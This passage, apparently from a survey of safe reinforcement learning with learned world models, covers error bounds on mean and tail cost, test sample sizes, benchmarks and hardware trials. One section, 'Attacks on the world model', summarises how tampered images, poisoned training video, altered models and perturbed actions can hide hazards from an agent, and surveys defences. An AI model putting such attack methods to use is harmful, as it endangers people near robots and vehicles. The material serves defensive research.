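The brackets are, in order, the model error, the sampling error from using a finite number of rollouts, and the optimisation error, which is how far the agent's own estimate was over budget when training stopped. Suppose the budget is 25 and the agent's estimate is 26. With unlimited rollouts, the same model would give 28, and the real figure is 33. The policy is 8 over budget, of which 5 is model error, 2 is sampling error and 1 is optimisation error.

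Simulation lemmas bound the model error, given an assumption about the model's accuracy. Concentration inequalities bound the sampling error, and convergence theorems for Lagrangian methods bound the optimisation error. The agent can calculate the optimisation error from its own estimate and reduce the sampling error with more computing time. It can't determine the model error without real data or prior knowledge, so ActSafe's theorem has to assume that the true dynamics are among the plausible models.

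### How model error reaches the mean and the tail

Suppose that for every state and action, the model's distribution over the next state and cost is within ε of the real one in total variation. The probability of any event then differs by at most ε between the two distributions.

Run a real and an imagined trajectory side by side under the same policy, and let them share their random draws as far as the two distributions allow. If they have agreed so far, they agree at the next step with probability at least 1 − ε. The chance that they separate within T steps is therefore at most

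1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ ≤ Tε.

If the total cost lies between 0 and C_max, separated trajectories differ in cost by at most C_max, so the mean cost shifts by at most C_max · T · ε.

Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula gives CVaR as a minimum over thresholds η between 0 and C_max. For each η, the overshoot term, max(cost − η, 0)/α, lies between 0 and C_max/α, so its average shifts by at most C_max · T · ε/α. The minimum over η therefore shifts by no more than that. *Provable Risk-Sensitive Distributional Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the same factor for the CVaR of return.

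With T = 15, ε = 0.001 and a cost of at most 1 per step, the mean shifts by at most 15 × 15 × 0.001 = 0.225, and the CVaR at α = 0.1 by at most 2.25. Over an episode of 1,000 steps, the bound on the mean is 1,000, which rules nothing out because the total cost can't exceed 1,000 anyway. A bound of 5 would require ε = 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the mean and 5 × 10⁻⁷ for the CVaR at the same α. Short rollouts don't avoid this problem, because the critic that estimates the remaining cost learned from the same model.

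The factor 1/α can actually be reached. Suppose α = 0.1 and the model predicts no cost for a policy, but 1.5 per cent of the policy's real trajectories cost 15 and the rest cost nothing. The predicted mean is too low by 0.225. The costly trajectories all fall in the worst tenth, so the predicted CVaR is too low by 2.25. CVaR is also the highest average cost that can be obtained by reweighting trajectories with no weight above 1/α, so here a trajectory that the model gets wrong can count up to ten times as much as it does in the mean. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this form of CVaR for return.

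A stricter risk level therefore requires a model that is more accurate where data are scarcest. Suppose the model is perfect except near hazards, where ε is 0.1, and 1 per cent of the recorded steps are near hazards. Its average error over the data is only 0.001. But a trajectory that spends 15 steps near a hazard accumulates an error of 1.5, which makes the bound useless for the trajectories that make up the tail.

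### How tight these bounds are

The bound Tε overcounts, because two trajectories can't separate twice. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, keep the exact expression 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ at each step t and add up the errors as they occur. Applied to cost with ε = 0.001, their argument lowers the bound on the mean over 1,000 steps from 1,000 to about 368. They also show that no smaller bound holds in general. In their example, adapted to cost, the model predicts that a robot always stays safe, but the real robot has a 0.1 per cent chance per step of getting stuck in an unsafe state, so its expected cost over 1,000 steps is about 368.

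Total variation can also be large when the model's error is small. If the real dynamics are deterministic and the model misplaces the robot by a millimetre, the real and predicted outcomes do not overlap, so ε is 1, its maximum. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that total variation is hard to estimate or minimise directly.

In *On Training in Imagination*, Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) instead measure the distance between the predicted and real next states, and treat errors in the reward head separately. They checked their bound on the gap in return in 525 small simulated systems. It held in all of them, but at the median it was about 65 times larger than the actual gap. In the least favourable systems it was almost exact, so a designer can't assume that the actual gap is much smaller than the bound.

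The bound requires that small differences between states hardly grow over time. With SafeDreamer's discount factor of 0.997, the dynamics and the policy together must amplify a difference by less than 0.3 per cent per step. The reward must also change gradually with the state, and a cost that jumps from 0 to 1 on contact does not meet this condition.

### Sampling error in the tail

The agent sees only N rollouts from its model. For independent rollouts, a standard inequality limits how far the sampled distribution of total cost can understate the true one. With probability at least 1 − δ, the fraction of sampled rollouts below any given cost exceeds the model's true fraction by at most

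κ = √( ln(1/δ) / (2N) ).

Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees*, combine this with model error. Both errors displace the distribution of total cost, so they add up to D = Tε + κ. If D is less than α, then

real CVaR_α ≤ (D/α) · C_max + (1 − D/α) · (sampled CVaR at level α − D).

The bound assumes that a fraction D of real trajectories has the greatest possible cost and never showed up in the sample. It fills the rest of the tail with the worst rollouts that did. For a policy whose sampled rollouts all had zero cost, with T = 15, ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, it gives:

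| Imagined rollouts | Bound on the real mean | Bound on the real CVaR, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.81 | 8.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.41 | 4.1 |
| 100,000 | 0.28 | 2.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.24 | 2.4 |
| Unlimited | 0.225 | 2.25 |

More rollouts reduce the sampling error but not the model error. At α = 0.01, the model error alone (Tε = 0.015) exceeds α, so no number of rollouts gives a useful bound. Timor and colleagues prove a similar result for policy gradients, where averaging over rollouts reduces the effect of random noise in the predicted reward but not the effect of a systematic bias. A cost head that consistently underestimates collisions has a systematic bias.

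The inequality behind κ is loose when bad outcomes are rare. *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* (2023) gives a sharper rate, with an error that shrinks roughly as 1/√(Nα). At that rate, reducing α from 0.1 to 0.01 requires ten times as many rollouts for the same accuracy. All these results require fresh rollouts, because cost estimates from the batch that the agent used to choose its policy tend to be too low.

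Pariente and Indelman can replace Tε with the expected sum of the errors along the simulated trajectories, so steps where the model is accurate add little. They can compute these errors because they plan with a simplified version of a known model, but an agent that learns its model has no exact version to compare it with.

The paper also proposes replacing C_max with the largest sampled cost when D is too large, and claims that the result still holds with high probability. That isn't true in general. If every simulated trajectory costs 2 but a tenth of the real ones cost 200, then D is 0.1 and the real CVaR at α = 0.1 is 200, while the proposed bound is always 2.

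### Tightening the budget

If a designer can bound the sum of the three errors by m, training the agent to a budget of d − m instead of d keeps the real cost within d. This reduces the reward by an amount that depends on the slack, ζ, which is the difference between the budget and the lowest achievable cost.

For a constraint on the mean, it is easy to bound the return lost by tightening the budget by a margin m. Let ζ be the slack, the original budget minus the lowest achievable expected cost. If m is no larger than ζ, the agent can follow the safest policy with probability m/ζ, chosen at the start of each episode, and the best policy otherwise. This keeps the expected cost at least m below the budget and loses a fraction m/ζ of the difference in return between the two policies. For example, if the budget is 25, the best policy always costs 25 and earns 20, and the safest costs nothing and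 earns 5, then a margin of 5 requires the safest policy in a fifth of episodes and loses 3 units of return. If the lowest achievable cost were 22, the slack would be 3 and no policy could meet the tightened budget. *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP* (2022) also finds a loss proportional to the margin divided by the slack.

Mixing works much less well for CVaR. In the same example at α = 0.1, if the agent chooses the safest policy in half of all episodes, the worst tenth of episodes still have an average cost of 25. To bring the CVaR down to 20, the agent must use that policy in 92 per cent of episodes and loses 13.8. A policy that changes its route may do better than random mixing, but the simple guarantee no longer holds.

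A margin also takes more data. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) studies agents that store every state and action in a table and constrain mean cost. If the final policy may exceed the budget slightly, the number of learning episodes grows with H³, where H is the length of an episode. If it may not exceed the budget, the algorithm tightens the budget during learning and the number grows with H⁵/ζ², where ζ is the slack, the gap between the budget and the lowest mean cost any policy can achieve. For H = 100, the stricter requirement takes 100 times as many episodes with a slack of 10 and 10,000 times as many with a slack of 1, ignoring constants. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (2022) proves, for a related setting, that every algorithm needs more data as the slack shrinks.

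### Deep SPI: staying close to the data

The bounds based on ε need an accurate model at every state and action. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that such accuracy is hard to achieve or even assess. It describes later results that measure the error only on recorded data and add a term for how far the new policy departs from the one that collected the data.

*Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025; SPI stands for safe policy improvement) extends this idea to world models with learned latent states. The goal is to prevent model exploitation. In the paper's example, a model predicts a reward of 20 in a region where the real rewards are negative, and the mistake hardly affects its training loss because the current policy almost never goes there.

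Their remedy is to limit each update. Let D_max be the largest factor by which an update raises the probability of any action. They prove that

real improvement ≥ imagined improvement − E,

where the modelling error E is

average episode length × prediction error × [ 1/(1/D_max − γ) + 1/(1 − γ) ].

The prediction error is a weighted sum of the errors in reward and in the next latent state, averaged over the states that the current policy visits. The theorem assumes that

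- D_max is below 1/γ, no action's probability falls too sharply, and the set of possible actions stays the same;
- every episode eventually ends and the environment resets;
- the encoder stays fixed during the policy update;
- nearby latent states have similar predicted rewards and futures.

These conditions are demanding. With γ = 0.99, D_max must be below 1.0101, so an action's probability can rise from 20 per cent to at most 20.2 per cent. If D_max is 1.005 and episodes last 1,000 steps, E is about 299,000 times the prediction error. An imagined gain of 1 then guarantees a real gain only if the prediction error is below about three millionths.

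The practical algorithm, DeepSPI, modifies PPO, which discourages large changes in action probabilities but doesn't prevent them. PPO also commonly allows changes of 10 or 20 per cent, far outside the theorem's range. Delgrange and colleagues tested DeepSPI on 57 Atari games with added randomness. DeepSPI scored higher overall than both PPO and DeepMDP, a version of PPO with similar prediction losses but no limit on how those losses change the policy. It also learned more accurate transitions than DeepMDP.

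DeepSPI updates its policy on real experience and uses the world model only to shape the latent state. Its variant DreamSPI trains the policy on imagined trajectories, as a latent-imagination agent does. DreamSPI learned sensible behaviour in several games, but its median score was lower than those of PPO and DeepMDP.

In this work, an update is "safe" if it does not make the return much worse. There is no cost or budget, so an update that raises the return from 10 to 11 and the number of collisions from 40 to 60 counts as a safe improvement. The bound on the gap between model and reality should also apply to a predicted cost under the same assumptions, but it would cover only the mean. *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (2023) covers the tail by bounding the CVaR of cost for policies close to the current one, without a world model.

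### Why zero violations need prior knowledge

In the fork described earlier, one of two actions, A or B, leads over a cliff. Suppose the safe action has cost 0, the dangerous one has cost 50, and the budget for mean cost is 10. If the agent chooses A with probability p, its expected cost is 50p if A is dangerous and 50(1 − p) if B is. These add up to 50, so at least one of them is 25 or more. Whatever p is, the agent exceeds its budget in at least one of the two possible worlds. Imagined trajectories don't help, because a model with no data on A or B has no basis for telling them apart.

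Prior knowledge changes this. Suppose the agent knows a third action that always costs 4, and knows that no action costs more than 50. It can try A with probability q and take the known action otherwise, as long as

4(1 − q) + 50q ≤ 10,

which allows q to be up to 0.13. If A turns out to be harmless, the agent can choose it more often. If the known action cost exactly 10, q would have to be zero and the agent could never learn anything new. The safe policy therefore needs to be strictly within budget.

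A limit on CVaR allows less exploration than the mean constraint. At α = 0.1, even a 10 per cent chance of trying A could mean that every outcome in the worst tenth has a cost of 50. To keep the CVaR at 10 or below, the probability q of trying A can be at most 0.013, a tenth of what the mean constraint allows.

*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021) makes the same distinction for mean cost. An agent that knows a strictly safe policy and its cost can avoid violations throughout learning with high probability. If it knows only that such a policy exists, the guarantee weakens to a bounded total violation. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024) suggests that the stronger assumption is often realistic because many systems have a "do-nothing" policy, though doing nothing is safer for a parked robot than for a car in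 moving traffic.

### What Lagrangian convergence results promise

Most convergence results for Lagrange multipliers concern an average over training. The reason is visible in the update λₖ₊₁ = max(0, λₖ + μ(Cₖ − d)), where Cₖ is the mean cost of the policy at update k and μ is the step size. The multiplier rises by at least μ(Cₖ − d) each time. If it starts at zero, adding up K updates gives

average of (Cₖ − d) ≤ (final λ)/(μK).

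With μ = 0.01, a final multiplier of 2 and 1,000 updates, the average excess is at most 0.2. But if the budget is 25, policies that alternate between costs of 0 and 50 meet it on average, even though every second policy has twice the allowed cost. Liu, Li and Yang's measure of violation during learning also lets safe episodes cancel unsafe ones.

To use such a guarantee after training, the agent would have to store every policy and draw one at random for each episode. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, note that any single policy in the mixture may violate the constraint badly. In practice, people deploy the last policy. In an experiment in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023), a standard method's last policy violated the constraint because the method oscillated. The PID rule hardly oscillated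 but settled on a policy with much less reward than the best one.

Newer theorems cover the last policy itself. The method of Lu and colleagues rewards randomness in the policy and shrinks the multiplier slightly at every update. In the spring model of cost and multiplier described earlier, the shrinkage changes the second equation to dλ/dt = K(C − d) − rλ, where K is the multiplier's rate of adjustment and r is the rate of shrinkage. The extra term acts as friction, so the oscillation dies out. But the cost settles slightly above the budget, at d + ra/(bK), and a more accurate result requires a smaller r and more updates. For agents that use tables, the number of policy-gradient evaluations grows as 1/error^3.5, so halving the error takes about 11 times as many evaluations.

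Even when the last policy converges, all the earlier ones may violate the constraint. Violations in imagined trajectories are harmless, but agents such as LAMBDA also use some of the earlier policies to collect real episodes. The convergence theorems also assume that the algorithm can evaluate each policy's cost accurately, and they apply to tabular or simple parametric policies. For a neural network trained in a learned model, they describe how the multiplier should behave but do not bound the real cost.

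## How the agents are tested and where they fail

No theorem bounds the real cost of a neural network trained in a learned model, so evidence that such an agent is safe has to come from tests. Most published tests measure the mean cost of a final policy over fairly few episodes. The table below compares LAMBDA and CERL, two latent world-model agents, with Yang's WCSAC and two recent studies of model-free agents. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) introduces a fast new set of test environments, and *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) tests agents in simulated driving.

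| Agent or study | Constraint | Budget | Training runs | Test episodes | Cost figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBDA | mean | 25 | 5 | 10 | mean, and cost rate in training |
| CERL | mean | 25 | 5 | 10 per run | mean, throughout training |
| WCSAC, quantile critic | CVaR | 25 | 10 | 1,000 | mean and CVaR |
| Tomilin and colleagues | mean | 25 | 10 | 128 | mean, and excess over budget in training |
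| Tetteh and Fleming, hardest setting | mean | 25 | 10 | 50 per run | mean, and share of episodes over 25 and over 100 |

SafeDreamer's camera results come from five training runs per task, and ActSafe's come from ten. Even papers that constrain the tail of the cost distribution, such as those by Keswani and colleagues and by Chu and colleagues, don't always report results for that tail.

### How many episodes a tail constraint needs

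Suppose the constraint limits the average cost of the worst 5 per cent of episodes. A test of ten episodes has a 60 per cent chance (0.95¹⁰) of including none of them. A tester needs 59 episodes for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one, and more than that to estimate their average cost reliably.

For N independent episodes, the 95 per cent margin of error of an estimated CVaR is roughly

1.96 · √( [s² + (1 − α)e²] / (αN) ),

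where e is the average amount by which tail episodes exceed the value at risk, and s is the standard deviation of their costs. The sample contains about αN tail episodes. The term with e² is there because that number varies from one sample to the next.

As an example, take a policy whose episode costs have an exponential distribution with a mean of 10. Both s and e are then 10 at every risk level:

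| Risk level α | True CVaR | Episodes for a margin of ±5 | Episodes for a margin of ±2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the mean) | 10 | 16 | 97 |
| 0.5 | 16.9 | 47 | 289 |
| 0.1 | 33.0 | 292 | 1,825 |
| 0.05 | 40.0 | 600 | 3,746 |
| 0.01 | 56.1 | 3,058 | 19,112 |

This policy's mean cost is well within a budget of 25, but its cost at α = 0.05 is far over it. Sixteen episodes are enough to show that the mean is within budget, but showing the overrun at α = 0.05 takes hundreds. Even more episodes are needed when costs are large but rare. Robot B, for example, spends 400 steps against a pillar in one episode out of 20. Its CVaR at α = 0.1 is 200, and estimating that to within 20 takes about 7,300 episodes.

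The same algorithm can produce a safe policy in one training run and a dangerous one in the next, so more episodes don't make up for too few runs. Tomilin and colleagues trained eight agents 20 times on each of eight tasks to see how quickly the results settle. The 95 per cent interval extended about 90 per cent either side of the average score with two runs, 40 per cent with three and 22 per cent with five. With ten runs, it extended about 5 per cent on the easiest tasks and still about 30 per cent on the hardest. In two tasks the interval was narrower with three runs than with 20, because the first three happened to agree.

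### Costs that an average can hide

Tetteh and Fleming counted how often episode costs far exceeded the mean-cost budget of 25 for a standard agent, PPO with a Lagrange multiplier. In their easiest traffic setting, 14 per cent of episodes had a cost above 100. The mean could still be under 25, so reporting only the mean could have made these policies look safe. In the hardest setting, the share was 31.6 per cent, which means the mean cost was at least 31.6 and these policies also failed the constraint they were trained to meet. All the test scenarios came from the training pool, so unfamiliar roads don't explain the failures.

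Tetteh and Fleming's own method adds a reward based on how well each camera image matches a written description of good driving. In the hardest setting, it reduced the share of episodes over 100 from 31.6 to 19.4 per cent. But 28.6 per cent of its episodes had no cost and a return below 20, compared with 5.2 per cent for the standard agent, so part of the gain may come from cars that did very little. When they trained a second set of agents with the same settings, the share of episodes over 100 changed by about 7 to 8 percentage points at each difficulty level. The 12-point improvement is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain.

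### CRAX and what its speed makes possible

CRAX has eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, including navigating among hazards, running under a speed limit and walking under a low ceiling. It simulates thousands of robots at once on a graphics card. On three tasks that are also in Safety-Gymnasium, it ran at 340,000 to about 1 million steps per second, 25 to 180 times Safety-Gymnasium's best speed on the same machine. The whole evaluation took two weeks on one card, and Tomilin and colleagues estimate that it would have taken nearly a year with Safety-Gymnasium.

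This speed mainly helps with repeated training. Even at 20,000 steps per second, 600 test episodes of 1,000 steps take 30 seconds, so slow simulation is a poor reason for leaving out the tail, though an agent that searches through a world model before each action would take much longer. The published CRAX results also give mean costs, but ten runs of 128 episodes provide 1,280 episodes per agent and task. If the runs produced similar policies and costs were distributed as in the exponential example, that would be enough to estimate the CVaR at α = 0.05 to within about 3.4.

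CRAX improves on Safety Gym's cost rate as a measure of harm during training. It averages

max(C − d, 0)/d

over training, where C is the current policy's mean episode cost. If training alternates between policies that cost 0 and 50, as in the earlier example, the cost rate exactly matches a budget of 25. The CRAX measure is 0.5, which means that the agent was over budget by half the budget on average.

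None of the seven safety methods tested was best everywhere. PPO with a Lagrange multiplier met the budget in 23 of the 24 combinations of task and level, but had the highest reward of the safe agents in only two. P3O, which raises a penalty when the agent goes over budget, had the highest reward in eight and met the budget in 17. It also did the most harm during training. On a speed-limit task with a humanoid robot, it went over budget in training by an average of more than the budget itself, although its final policy complied.

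The rankings also depend on tuning. PPO has a general setting that limits how far each update can change the policy. When Tomilin and colleagues lowered it from 0.3 to 0.1, three agents' rewards on a pushing task rose from 25–34 to about 81, overtaking the previous leader.

No agent learned a useful policy from camera images on five of the eight tasks, even with no constraint. Latent world models were designed for image input, but CRAX has so far tested only model-free agents, so it is unknown how LAMBDA's successors would do on these tasks.

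### When the model imagines a success

An agent's world model can also be wrong in ways that a test of the agent's final cost doesn't explain. In *WorldOracle*, Duan, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared seven models' predictions with real events. They recorded 335 episodes in which two types of robot, or human hands, picked up fruit, hung towels, poured water and closed drawers. Each model received the opening camera view and the recorded actions, or an equivalent description of the movement, and generated a video of what should happen next. About 40 per cent of attempts failed in the episodes that people carried out or controlled remotely.

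In one of those attempts, the real gripper closed without catching the fruit, but the model's video showed it lifting the fruit. The arm's movement in a video can be nearly right even when the outcome is wrong. Over the first 30 seconds with the AgiBot G2 robot, the model Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 out of 100 for the arm's position and 45.4 for the object's. The best model overall, GE-Sim 2.0, scored 72.5 for predicting outcomes correctly in the first 30 seconds and 60.3 over whole episodes of about two minutes. The other four models tested on that robot scored between 33 and 42 over whole episodes.

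These models generate video and have no cost constraint, but SafeDojo trains its policy in a model of this kind. Most costs arise during contact, so a model that predicts the arm well but the object poorly is inaccurate when the cost head relies on its predictions.

Suppose that a robot drops something in 8 per cent of episodes, at a cost of 50 each time. At α = 0.1, the true CVaR is 40. If the model predicts successful grasps in half of those episodes, the predicted CVaR is 20, and the policy appears to meet a budget of 25. Errors in both directions would do less damage, because imagined drops that never happen would offset the missing ones. Training makes a one-sided error worse by moving the policy towards actions whose failures the model misses.

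Setting the Lagrange multiplier from real episodes, as Keswani and colleagues do, only partly solves this. If the model predicts no cost for either a careful grasp or a careless one, no multiplier gives the agent a reason to prefer the careful one. The multiplier can help only after the agent has recorded real failures and learned to predict them.

WorldOracle's scores count false successes and false failures together, so they don't measure the size of the bias. Duan and colleagues did design their data to test for it. About 20 per cent of the attempts in their training set for the AgiBot robot were failed or clumsy, so that models would not learn to predict success after every action. Wang and colleagues recommend a more direct test, which evaluates each plan in a fixed set, from the same starting state, in both the world model and an independent simulator or test area. The test counts the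 dangerous plans that the model accepts, which matter far more for a cost constraint, separately from the safe plans that it rejects.

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic. They argue in *WorldEval* that world models can reliably replace real trials for comparing robot policies. Both findings can be true, because a model that predicts half the true cost for every policy still ranks the policies correctly. Researchers could use it to find the safest of ten policies, but not to check whether that policy stays within the cost budget.

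### Searching for the failures that a model can imagine

Sometimes the model can predict a failure, but the sampled rollouts don't contain it. *STRESSDREAM* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) searches for such failures in video models that turn random noise into a prediction. The user describes a bad event, such as coffee beans spilling. A vision-language model judges whether the event happens in the generated video, and the method adjusts the noise to make the event more likely. The method also keeps the noise statistically similar to ordinary random noise, since otherwise the search could produce impossible videos.

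The search raised the share of bad outcomes detected from 54 to 94 per cent. When a robot policy used the results to avoid risky actions, its success rate rose from 39 to 71 per cent. The method suits a shield or planner that must check whether a disaster is plausible. It doesn't replace random rollouts for estimating CVaR, because the search finds bad outcomes much more often than they would occur by chance. It also can't find a failure that has zero probability under the model.

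### When the world changes

All of these errors can grow when conditions differ from the training data. WorldOracle includes a second robot, YAM, for which the models trained on public data with different scenes and tasks. GE-Sim 2.0's score for keeping the robot's movement correct in all camera views fell from 97.5 on AgiBot to 64.1 on YAM, and its outcome score over whole episodes fell from 60.3 to 49.4. Cosmos 3's outcome score, however, was higher on YAM. Duan and colleagues warn against treating this as a controlled comparison.

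Studies surveyed by Wang and colleagues show that the background alone can disrupt an agent. A world model may use much of its capacity to predict parts of the scene that change in a regular way but have nothing to do with the task. The RePo training method makes latent states less sensitive to such distractions by keeping information that helps predict dynamics and reward. Like TD-MPC2, it could also discard information about a hazard that affects only cost.

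### Attacks on the world model

An attacker can deliberately create the same gap between imagined and real cost. Suppose an altered image removes a pillar from the agent's latent state. Every imagined trajectory starts from that state, so the predicted cost is zero at any risk level. Ensemble members that all receive the same false state are unlikely to disagree. A shield that relies on that state also allows the action, so the agent hits the pillar even though its imagined trajectories satisfy the cost constraint.

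Wang and colleagues describe attacks at several points in the agent's loop:

- **Observations.** Small changes to camera images made simulated Dreamer-type agents perform worse. In another study, false records of other vehicles' movements led some simulated planners into collisions.
- **Training data.** A driving model trained on tampered video learned to leave a clearly visible rider out of its predictions. A driving policy built on that model then planned paths that did not avoid the rider, although nobody had tampered with the policy's own training labels.
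- **The model itself.** Researchers altered a model of a cart balancing a pole so that control became much worse, while the model's accuracy on held-out data did not. A standard accuracy check would therefore have missed the change.
- **Actions.** One attack changed a robot's actions but left its predicted future almost the same. A cost computed from that future would barely change either.

Most of this evidence comes from simulation or recorded data, and most of it measures lost performance rather than the cost of a constrained agent. The rider experiment, for example, tested only planned paths, without a moving vehicle. The damage also depends on how much the agent relies on its predictions. In one robot system, directly corrupting the predicted future had little effect on the task because the robot's decisions hardly depended on that prediction.

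The defences are less developed. Several methods can find poisoned examples or hidden triggers in trained networks, but they were not designed for a complete world-model agent. Another defence compares the model's predictions with what the sensors report. This comparison detected unexpected forces on a real quadcopter, though recovering from a problem is harder than detecting it. Research on other control systems shows that an attacker can keep the difference between predictions and sensor readings small while the state estimate drifts away from the truth.

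Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that safety layers use partly independent sensors and models. They also point out that the way to undo an attack depends on what it changed. If the attack affected only one image, replacing that image is enough. But if a policy has already trained on corrupted predictions, restoring the original world model does not repair the policy.

### Physical robots and vehicles

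A few agents have learned directly on hardware, including RACER on a small car and Frauenknecht and colleagues' agent on a one-wheeled robot, which needed only 11 minutes of experience. DayDreamer, an earlier system based on Dreamer, also learned on physical robots. Wang and colleagues caution that learning from less experience doesn't by itself mean safer exploration.

More often, researchers train the agent on recordings or in simulation and then test it briefly on a robot. Kim and colleagues' controller, which used thermal images, lifted the hot wax in all 20 trials, but its true failure rate could still be as high as 14 per cent. SafeDojo achieved safe success in 70 per cent of 50 real-robot trials, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Both demonstrations are useful, but they include too few trials to verify a constraint on the worst 5 per cent of outcomes.

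A person controlled the robot remotely or did the task by hand in 275 of WorldOracle's test episodes, about nine hours in total. A trained policy controlled the robot in the other 60. In the TRANSIC project, people corrected a robot's actions to reveal where training in simulation had left it unprepared. Such corrections prevent accidents, so an accident count means little unless the testers also record when someone stepped in. Wang and colleagues recommend moving from recorded data and simulation to a restricted test area with explicit rules for human takeover, and reporting every intervention and near miss.

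When methods are compared both in simulation and on real hardware, the same method tends to be safer in both, but by different margins. SafeDojo's lead over SafeVLA was about four times as large on real robot arms as in simulation. RACER's advantage over soft actor-critic was smaller on the real car than on simulated flat ground, though the real trial had only a few crashes.

Checking the tail on a real robot is slow. If each episode lasts two minutes, as in WorldOracle, the 600 episodes needed in the exponential example would take 20 hours, not counting the time to reset the scene. They would also include about 6,000 unsafe steps, because the policy's mean cost is 10 per episode. A simulator can run the same test without harm, but the tester has to show that it reproduces rare accidents accurately.
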